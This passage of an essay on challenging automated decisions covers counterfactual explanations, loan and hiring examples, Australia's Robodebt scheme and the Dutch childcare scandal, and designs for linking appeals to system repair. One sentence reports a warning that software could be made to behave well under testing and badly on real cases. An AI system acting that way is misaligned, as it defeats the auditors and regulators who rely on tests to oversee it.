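To make this case, she has to see the income on record and get someone to rerun the model, neither of which requires an explanation. The counterfactual letter exposed the mistake only by luck, because it happened to quote her income as $40,000. Huang and Grote make this point about Aisha, the mortgage applicant whose bank had her debt ratio wrong. Clerical errors are more or less random, so no procedure for choosing counterfactuals will reliably pick the field that contains one. They recommend the simpler step of having the bank check the whole record with her.

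The theorem also assumes that she can prove what the true data are. Payslips will usually prove a salary, but a carpenter who earns $2,000 one month and $6,000 the next has no single monthly income to prove, and reasonable people could enter different figures for him. Proving that you did not take out a loan in another city is even harder, and the applicant got her default removed only because the bank could trace it to the other woman.

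### Relevant evidence left out

A file can be accurate and still omit something important. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student who produces handwritten notes and earlier drafts after a professor accuses them of cheating. Extra evidence E is *overruling evidence* if the epistemically correct decision from x and E together differs from the correct decision from x alone. The brother's guarantee would count if it raised the loan applicant's true chance of repaying from 78% to, say, 84%.

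This rests on the principle of total evidence, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap put forward in 1947. It requires beliefs to rest on everything one knows. Decision theory supports the principle. Graves (1989) recounts in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* that L. J. Savage and I. J. Good each showed that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who updates on it properly. Graves extends the result to uncertain information, such as a document that a bank only half trusts.

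In their own version, Freiesleben and colleagues claim that a bank that makes the best use of more evidence will not, on average, increase its number of normatively wrong decisions. This is guaranteed only if the bank lends at a threshold of a 50% chance of repayment. Suppose the threshold is 80%, and 200 applicants each have an 82% chance of repaying. The bank lends to all of them, and 36 default. New evidence then divides them into 100 people with a 79% chance and 100 with an 85% chance. The bank now refuses the first group, 79 of whom would have repaid, and lends to the second, 15 of whom default. Its wrong decisions have risen from 36 to 94.

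The bank is still better off by its own measure. A threshold of 0.80 makes sense if one default costs it as much as failing to make four good loans. By that count, its losses fall from 144 to 139. So the theorem holds as a claim about the bank's expected costs, and it gives the bank a reason to look at the guarantee. It doesn't imply that fewer people will lose loans they would have repaid.

The model has no field for a guarantee, so nobody can rerun it with the guarantee included. Instead, the applicant has to argue that the guarantee is worth at least two more points, and an officer has to judge whether she is right. She will also send only evidence that helps her, so the officer has to allow for evidence she may have left out.

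The best evidence on how well people make such judgments comes from Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, which studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. An officer reviewing one signed guarantee has a narrower task than a judge with general discretion, and so might do better. But the result is still a good reason to ask reviewers to write down which new fact changed their minds, and to check later whether those borrowers repaid.

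### Whether the bank keeps to its own aims

All these arguments rest on standards the bank has already accepted. Freiesleben and colleagues see this as an advantage, because most disputes never reach a court and the two sides have to negotiate a settlement. An applicant who shows that she meets the bank's own test doesn't have to persuade it to adopt a different one.

An explanation is less useful for overturning a decision if the bank's stated aim is not its real one. Suppose the bank says it lends to people who will repay but actually wants to earn as much interest as possible. A careful borrower who would clear the loan early is then a poor customer, and proof that she would repay won't persuade the bank. The bank might also change its standards during the dispute, for example by announcing that the threshold for her type of loan is 0.87 when her corrected file scores 0.86. A reviewer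 can prevent this only if the bank has recorded its aim and its threshold before it decides.

Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that many real disputes are adversarial and leave open who should supply the evidence in those. They also say that the GDPR arguably already entitles people to all three kinds of evidence. That is plausible for left-out evidence, since Article 22(3) lets the applicant express her point of view, and for wrong data, since under a recital firms should correct inaccuracies. A right to know how 19 other models would have decided requires a more generous reading of the GDPR.

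The framework also doesn't help someone who objects to the standards themselves. A model trained on biased records could refuse her in a way that is epistemically correct but still discriminates. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside such ethical objections, which are the ones a counterfactual can help with most.

### What counterfactuals can and cannot find

Huang and Grote imagine Kenji, a job applicant who would have been hired with one more year of experience. He would also have been hired if he were white. The extra year may be the smaller change by the employer's measure, but they argue that Kenji may rely on the counterfactual about race, because race should have made no difference. That counterfactual gives him grounds, independent of any predictive error, to demand that the employer revoke the decision, though it doesn't prove that he was the best candidate.

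Such cases are rarely so simple. Kyle Behm, whom employers turned away after a personality test, could have used the counterfactual that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would still have had to show that his result reflected his bipolar disorder and that the disorder did not affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support this, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might have no such evidence.

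Ruling out discrimination also requires testing combinations of forbidden features, and the number of combinations grows quickly. An employer's model might give the same answer if an applicant were white or if she were a man, but a different one if she were a white man. Even if each feature has only one alternative value, there are 7 ways to change one or more of three features and 63 ways to change one or more of six.

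A model can also fail because a pattern that holds for most people doesn't hold for the person it is applied to. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual explanation is that he would not be if he ate meat. The link is reasonable in general, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. In Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, his diagnosis is evidence that the model left out. The counterfactual helped him see which of the many facts about himself to bring up, though it did not show that the prediction was wrong. He could use it only because he knew about iron, anaemia and his own condition.

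### Letting the applicant ask the questions

Many counterfactuals are true of any one decision, so an institution can choose to give one that is useless for a complaint. Huang and Grote propose that people query the model themselves, several times, and choose which inputs to change. Behm could have tested whether changing first his personality score and then his race altered the decision, instead of being told only that a doctorate would have got him the job.

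The number of queries has to be limited, because with enough answers someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. A person must then decide whether to test her most likely suspicions first or spread her queries over different kinds of fields. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows her own life better than anyone but can't tell which part of it matters, while a doctor knows what to ask. They therefore propose case workers who know the law, the model and earlier disputes, along with a short public document listing the features that usually matter most.

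Stewart suggests a similar scheme in which people would get 50 queries on the same version of the model that decided their case. Standard tests for protected characteristics would use 10 to 15 of them. In the paper's example, hiring software scores Maria, who is 58, at 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. This gives her grounds for an appeal rather than an automatic reversal, and the employer then has to justify the difference. Stewart also warns that a firm could make its software behave well during tests and badly on real applications, so regulators would have to run unannounced tests.

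Queries work better for some kinds of evidence than others. The loan applicant could enter her correct income, $46,000, and learn at once that it would have got her the loan, though she would still need the payslips to prove that figure. She could not find out how the rival models would decide unless the bank ran them for her, and she could not test her brother's guarantee because there is no field for it.

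The drawbacks include case workers' salaries and the risk that repeated queries will expose business secrets. Huang and Grote also worry that people who learn how a model works will adjust their applications to suit it, and that well-off people will find this easiest. They leave open how much of this a society should accept.

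## Do successful challenges repair the system?

Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 loan applicants a year, 1,000 of them wrongly, because its credit-history supplier matches people by name and date of birth and confuses some of them with others. If 5% of those 1,000 people complain and 80% of the complaints succeed, the bank grants 40 loans. The other 960 people go without, and because the supplier still matches people the same way, the bank wrongly refuses another 1,000 the next year.

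The bank's managers could easily miss this. Forty reversals among 10,000 refusals suggest an error rate of 0.4%, when the true rate is 10%. If nobody else complained, 80% of complaints would succeed, which is far too high an estimate of the error rate among all refusals. The managers would also have to notice that the 40 reversals had a common cause, but each looks like a separate clerical slip unless somebody compares the files.

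Australia's Robodebt scheme is an unusually well-documented case of successful challenges not repairing the system. Hundreds of people won their challenges, but the government kept raising debts by the same method.

### How Robodebt calculated debts

Many Australian welfare payments depend on a person's fortnightly earnings. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services searched automatically for people who had declared too little income. Justice Murphy (2021) describes the method, known as income averaging, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*. The system took a person's earnings from tax office records, spread them evenly over the fortnights in the period, and compared the result with what the person had declared. If the average was higher, the person had to explain the difference, and the department demanded repayment from those who didn't.

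In simplified notation, let A be her total pay over N fortnights, rₖ her declared income in fortnight k, and B(r) the benefit due to someone with income r. The alleged debt is

D = Σₖ [ B(rₖ) − B(A/N) ]

summed over the fortnights in which she received benefits. This is right only if she earned about A/N in each of them.

In an invented example, a carpenter earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then has no work for the 13 fortnights of winter and claims a benefit of $600 a fortnight. He declares his income correctly and owes nothing. But the formula uses his average income over the year, which is $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, then under the formula he is entitled to only $150 a fortnight in winter and has a debt of 13 × $450, or $5,850. Murphy thought it should have been obvious to senior officials and the responsible minister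 that many welfare recipients have irregular work.

According to Justice Beach in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. It took money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

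### What the tribunals decided

People could dispute a debt before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could consider new evidence and replace the department's decision. On 8 March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney, a law professor, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law. He directed the department to recalculate the debt from fortnightly pay records, which it had the legal power to obtain. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to the later Royal Commission's findings, says a Human Services lawyer found no legal error in the ruling. The department did not appeal.

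Carney made four more such rulings that year, and other members reached the same view. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister says the Commission counted 424 cases in which the tribunal rejected averaging for all or part of a debt. That is about one ruling for every 1,000 people who faced an unlawful debt.

Each ruling settled only the case before the tribunal. Human Services followed the rulings as far as was convenient but ignored them in running the scheme as a whole, reasoning that not every tribunal member agreed with Carney. It also failed to tell members hearing later cases about the earlier rulings or its decision not to appeal them. Those members could hardly find out for themselves, because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions.

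The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* points out that an appeal to the tribunal's second level would have made the argument public. In 2018 the Department of Social Services dropped an appeal that might have made it public, after internal legal advice that the case would bring the question of illegality into the open and undermine the "whole approach".

Neither department had a system for comparing results. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports testimony from the appeals branch manager that the branch's 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 per person per year. The staff had other work, but a few could have sorted the decisions by subject and read the ones about averaging. Reading them would not have been enough, because the lawyers who read Carney's ruling accepted his reasoning and the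 scheme still carried on.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme for almost three years from January 2017. The Ombudsman's 2017 report criticised the department's planning and communication but did not examine whether the debts were lawful. The office seems not to have known about the tribunal rulings. The Royal Commission concluded that Robodebt was a massive systemic failure on which individual review "could make no impression".

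### What stopped the scheme

Litigation in the Federal Court finally stopped Robodebt, nearly three years after Carney's first ruling. The scheme ended after the court found it unlawful in late 2019, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement issued with the report.

Unlike the tribunal's first level, a court could decide the legal question in public and for everyone. In 2021 Murphy declared that a debt was invalid if officials had relied solely on averaged tax data, without evidence that the person had probably earned a steady income. The declaration covered the whole group in a class action, including people who had never appealed.

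Disclosure also helped people obtain redress, but only after the Royal Commission had used its legal powers to extract documents. Murphy had approved a settlement of about $112 million and seen little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful. The Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants had not seen. The documents supported a new claim that officials had known of the illegality or been recklessly indifferent to it, and in 2026 Beach approved a second settlement worth up to $548.5 million on top of the first.

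The Dutch childcare benefits scandal had some of the same features, but the remedies were weaker. The tax authority used an algorithm to select benefit claims for fraud checks, and it treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. Officials then pursued the selected families for repayment under rigid rules. They could in theory review each file, but in practice the risk label was almost impossible to overcome. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) cites a parliamentary inquiry that called the result an unprecedented injustice. It also cites an assessment by the Venice Commission, a European body of constitutional experts, that blamed rigid enforcement, weak safeguards and a lack of effective remedies. Dutch families had more trouble winning their cases than Australian claimants, who often won but saw the government disregard the wider meaning of their victories. Removing nationality from the algorithm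 would not have repaired the Dutch system either, since officials would have applied the same harsh rules to the next families it selected.

### The Chancellor Trap

Niu, a researcher at Northern Arizona University, argues that AI will make failures like these harder to see. The name of the theory comes from imperial China, where emperors kept the right to decide but depended on officials for most of what they knew. In the Tang dynasty, court messengers became powerful by choosing which reports reached the emperor first. Under the Ming, secretaries attached a proposed reply to each document. The emperor could reject the reply, but he had too many documents to rework every one, so the draft usually became the decision. Niu thinks AI systems that search records, rank evidence and write drafts could gain the same kind of power without anyone intending it.

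The argument assumes that the person who signs a decision cannot check the whole record and finds it much easier to approve a fluent draft than to reconstruct the case. It also assumes that the AI system determines which evidence and options she sees, and that her organisation values speed and smooth operation. Outsiders learn about failures mainly through complaints and news reports. Under these conditions, an organisation may deal with problems internally, or deflect them, before they become public enough for anyone to contest.

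Niu states this in words, but it reduces to a short formula. If R is the number of failures and q is the share that become public, the number the public sees is

V = qR

Suppose there are 1,000 failures and q falls from 5% to 1%. Public failures drop from 50 to 10, although the system is no safer. They would also drop to 10 if q stayed at 5% and the number of failures fell to 200. Someone who sees only V cannot tell these cases apart.

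Niu looks for evidence in 80 yearly observations of ten wealthy democracies between 2016 and 2024. The study tests whether a country's score on a United Nations index of online government services predicts whether a public database recorded any AI incident there the following year. One model compares each country with itself over time and allows for a general trend. In that model, a rise of 0.1 in the index went with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. A second model met that standard but could use only six of the countries.

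This is weak support. The index measures online services, not AI use, and the database includes incidents at private companies, which a government could do little to conceal through its website. Niu also reports that once a country had any public incidents, online services made no clear difference to how many it had, but the 80 observations behind that result apparently include years with none. Niu acknowledges that the data cannot rule out the possibility that more capable administrations are safer.

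Robodebt, one of Niu's main examples, fits the theory only in part. Niu says the automated system shielded the Cabinet from the effects of its policy. But by 2017 the press, academics, advocacy groups and some politicians were complaining loudly, and Beach found that the scheme's problems were becoming well known. Officials, rather than the automated system, kept the tribunal rulings and legal advice out of public view, and the calculation itself was simple arithmetic. The government carried on despite plenty of warning, so making failures visible would not have been enough without someone who had to act on them.

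### How much understanding does repair need?

Stopping a bad system can take very little understanding of how it works. A minister who knew nothing about averaging but saw the tribunal repeatedly reject the same kind of debt would have had good reason to suspend the scheme. A state could have withdrawn COMPAS because of the error rates that Angwin's team calculated without access to its formula. This is the best case for relying on outcomes, because it applies even to a large neural network that no expert can explain. Withdrawing a system also protects people while experts are still arguing about the cause.

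Outcome data are much less helpful for deciding what to change, and they can hide the fault. More of the same hospital records would have made the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma patients look correct, and only someone who asked why asthma lowered the risk score could find the cause.

Niu cites a similar fault in a health-risk algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. The algorithm used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how ill they were, and so gave sicker Black patients too low a priority. Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this, because the repair had to begin with the choice of what to predict. The problem stayed largely hidden until outside researchers examined that choice.

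The Ombudsman's first report on Robodebt shows the same danger in a much simpler system. Clearer letters and better planning might have answered the report's criticisms, but the carpenter would still have received a demand for $5,850. Carney's ruling was more useful because he identified the faulty step and said what should replace it.

For both Carney's diagnosis and Obermeyer's, it was enough to know what the system treated as evidence of what, without tracing every calculation inside a neural network. The bank's case can be harder. If its model underrates carpenters, an analyst may establish this from repayment records without finding out which of the model's millions of numbers are responsible. She could collect better data, retrain the model and check whether the gap had closed. That might work, but without a diagnosis she would be working by trial and error, and the new model might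 underrate another group she hadn't thought to check.

Understanding also does nothing by itself. Government lawyers had identified the problem with averaging before Robodebt started, and others accepted Carney's analysis in 2017.

### Linking appeals to repair

From the start, Australia intended appeals to improve the system. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes former chief justice Gerard Brennan, who said that tribunal review should improve agencies' decisions generally as well as give justice in individual cases. Abiri likewise wants remedies that correct both the rules and the outcomes.

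| Design | What it could have changed in Robodebt | How an agency could still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The tribunal publishes important first-level rulings | Claimants and other tribunal members could have used Carney's reasoning from 2017 | Settle strong cases before there is a ruling |
| Staff report reversals and their causes to senior managers every quarter | Managers would have seen averaging come up repeatedly | Read the report and do nothing |
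| The agency takes a test case to a higher body | Everyone could have had a clear answer years earlier | Drop the appeal, as happened in 2018 |
| The agency must recheck similar decisions after a ruling | People who never appealed would have had their debts recalculated | Recheck them by its own reading of the law |

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended several measures of this kind. Departments would identify significant tribunal cases and bring them to senior officials, and the tribunal would publish first-level social security decisions with important legal or policy implications. The Commission also recommended restoring the Administrative Review Council, which advises on the whole system of review, and giving independent experts access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, at least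 in principle.

A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. Its legal objectives include improving the quality of government decisions, and it has a Guidance and Appeals Panel to deal quickly with significant issues. But the law restricts access to the panel in social security cases. In its 2025 *Social security inquiry Issues Paper*, the Administrative Review Council asks whether those restrictions are appropriate.

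The Ombudsman's 2024 report examined four agencies that together accounted for about 96% of new tribunal cases over an 11-month period. Only two had an agency-wide strategy for learning from the results, and neither had published it. The agencies made particularly little use of cases that settled. An agency has a reason to settle the cases it expects to lose, so a count of rulings alone could miss the clearest errors. The Ombudsman therefore recommended quarterly reports that include settlements and withdrawals as well as the rate at which the tribunal overturns decisions. It also suggested dedicated funding for test cases. The Australian tax office has long had a formal program for pursuing such cases.

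A dispute that began while the new tribunal was being set up shows how the last design in the table can fail. In August 2024 the old tribunal cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services was recalculating debts affected by income apportionment, another way of assigning earnings to fortnights. That October the department announced that it would review the affected debts using its own interpretation of the law, not the tribunal's. It may have had a respectable legal argument, but an agency that disagrees with a ruling should have to appeal it, as Murphy said the government should have done over Robodebt. Otherwise thousands of people have their debts reviewed under an interpretation that the tribunal has just questioned.

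There is little evidence yet that any of these designs reduces wrong decisions. The Ombudsman's report describes what agencies do and recommends better practice, but it doesn't measure whether errors fell afterwards. Reversal rates alone would be a poor measure, because they can fall when the agency improves, when it settles more cases, or when people give up appealing.

A random sample would be better, because it includes people who never complain. In 2016, for example, Human Services could have picked 200 averaged debts at random and obtained the pay records for each. If 20 had been wrong, it could have estimated an error rate of 10%, with a likely range of roughly 6% to 15%. Repeating this after a change would show whether the change had worked. Niu suggests a record, much like Tallam's, that would also help find the cause. A welfare system would log a standard code for why it left out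 each piece of evidence it had found. If Robodebt had kept a similar record that also covered missing evidence, an auditor could have counted how often it had no fortnightly pay records.

The Royal Commission proposed that the government consider a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions. That body could draw such samples, but the recommendation does not mention a power to suspend a system. A power to suspend would have been more useful in 2017, because Human Services already had a ruling that explained what was wrong and lawyers who agreed with it.
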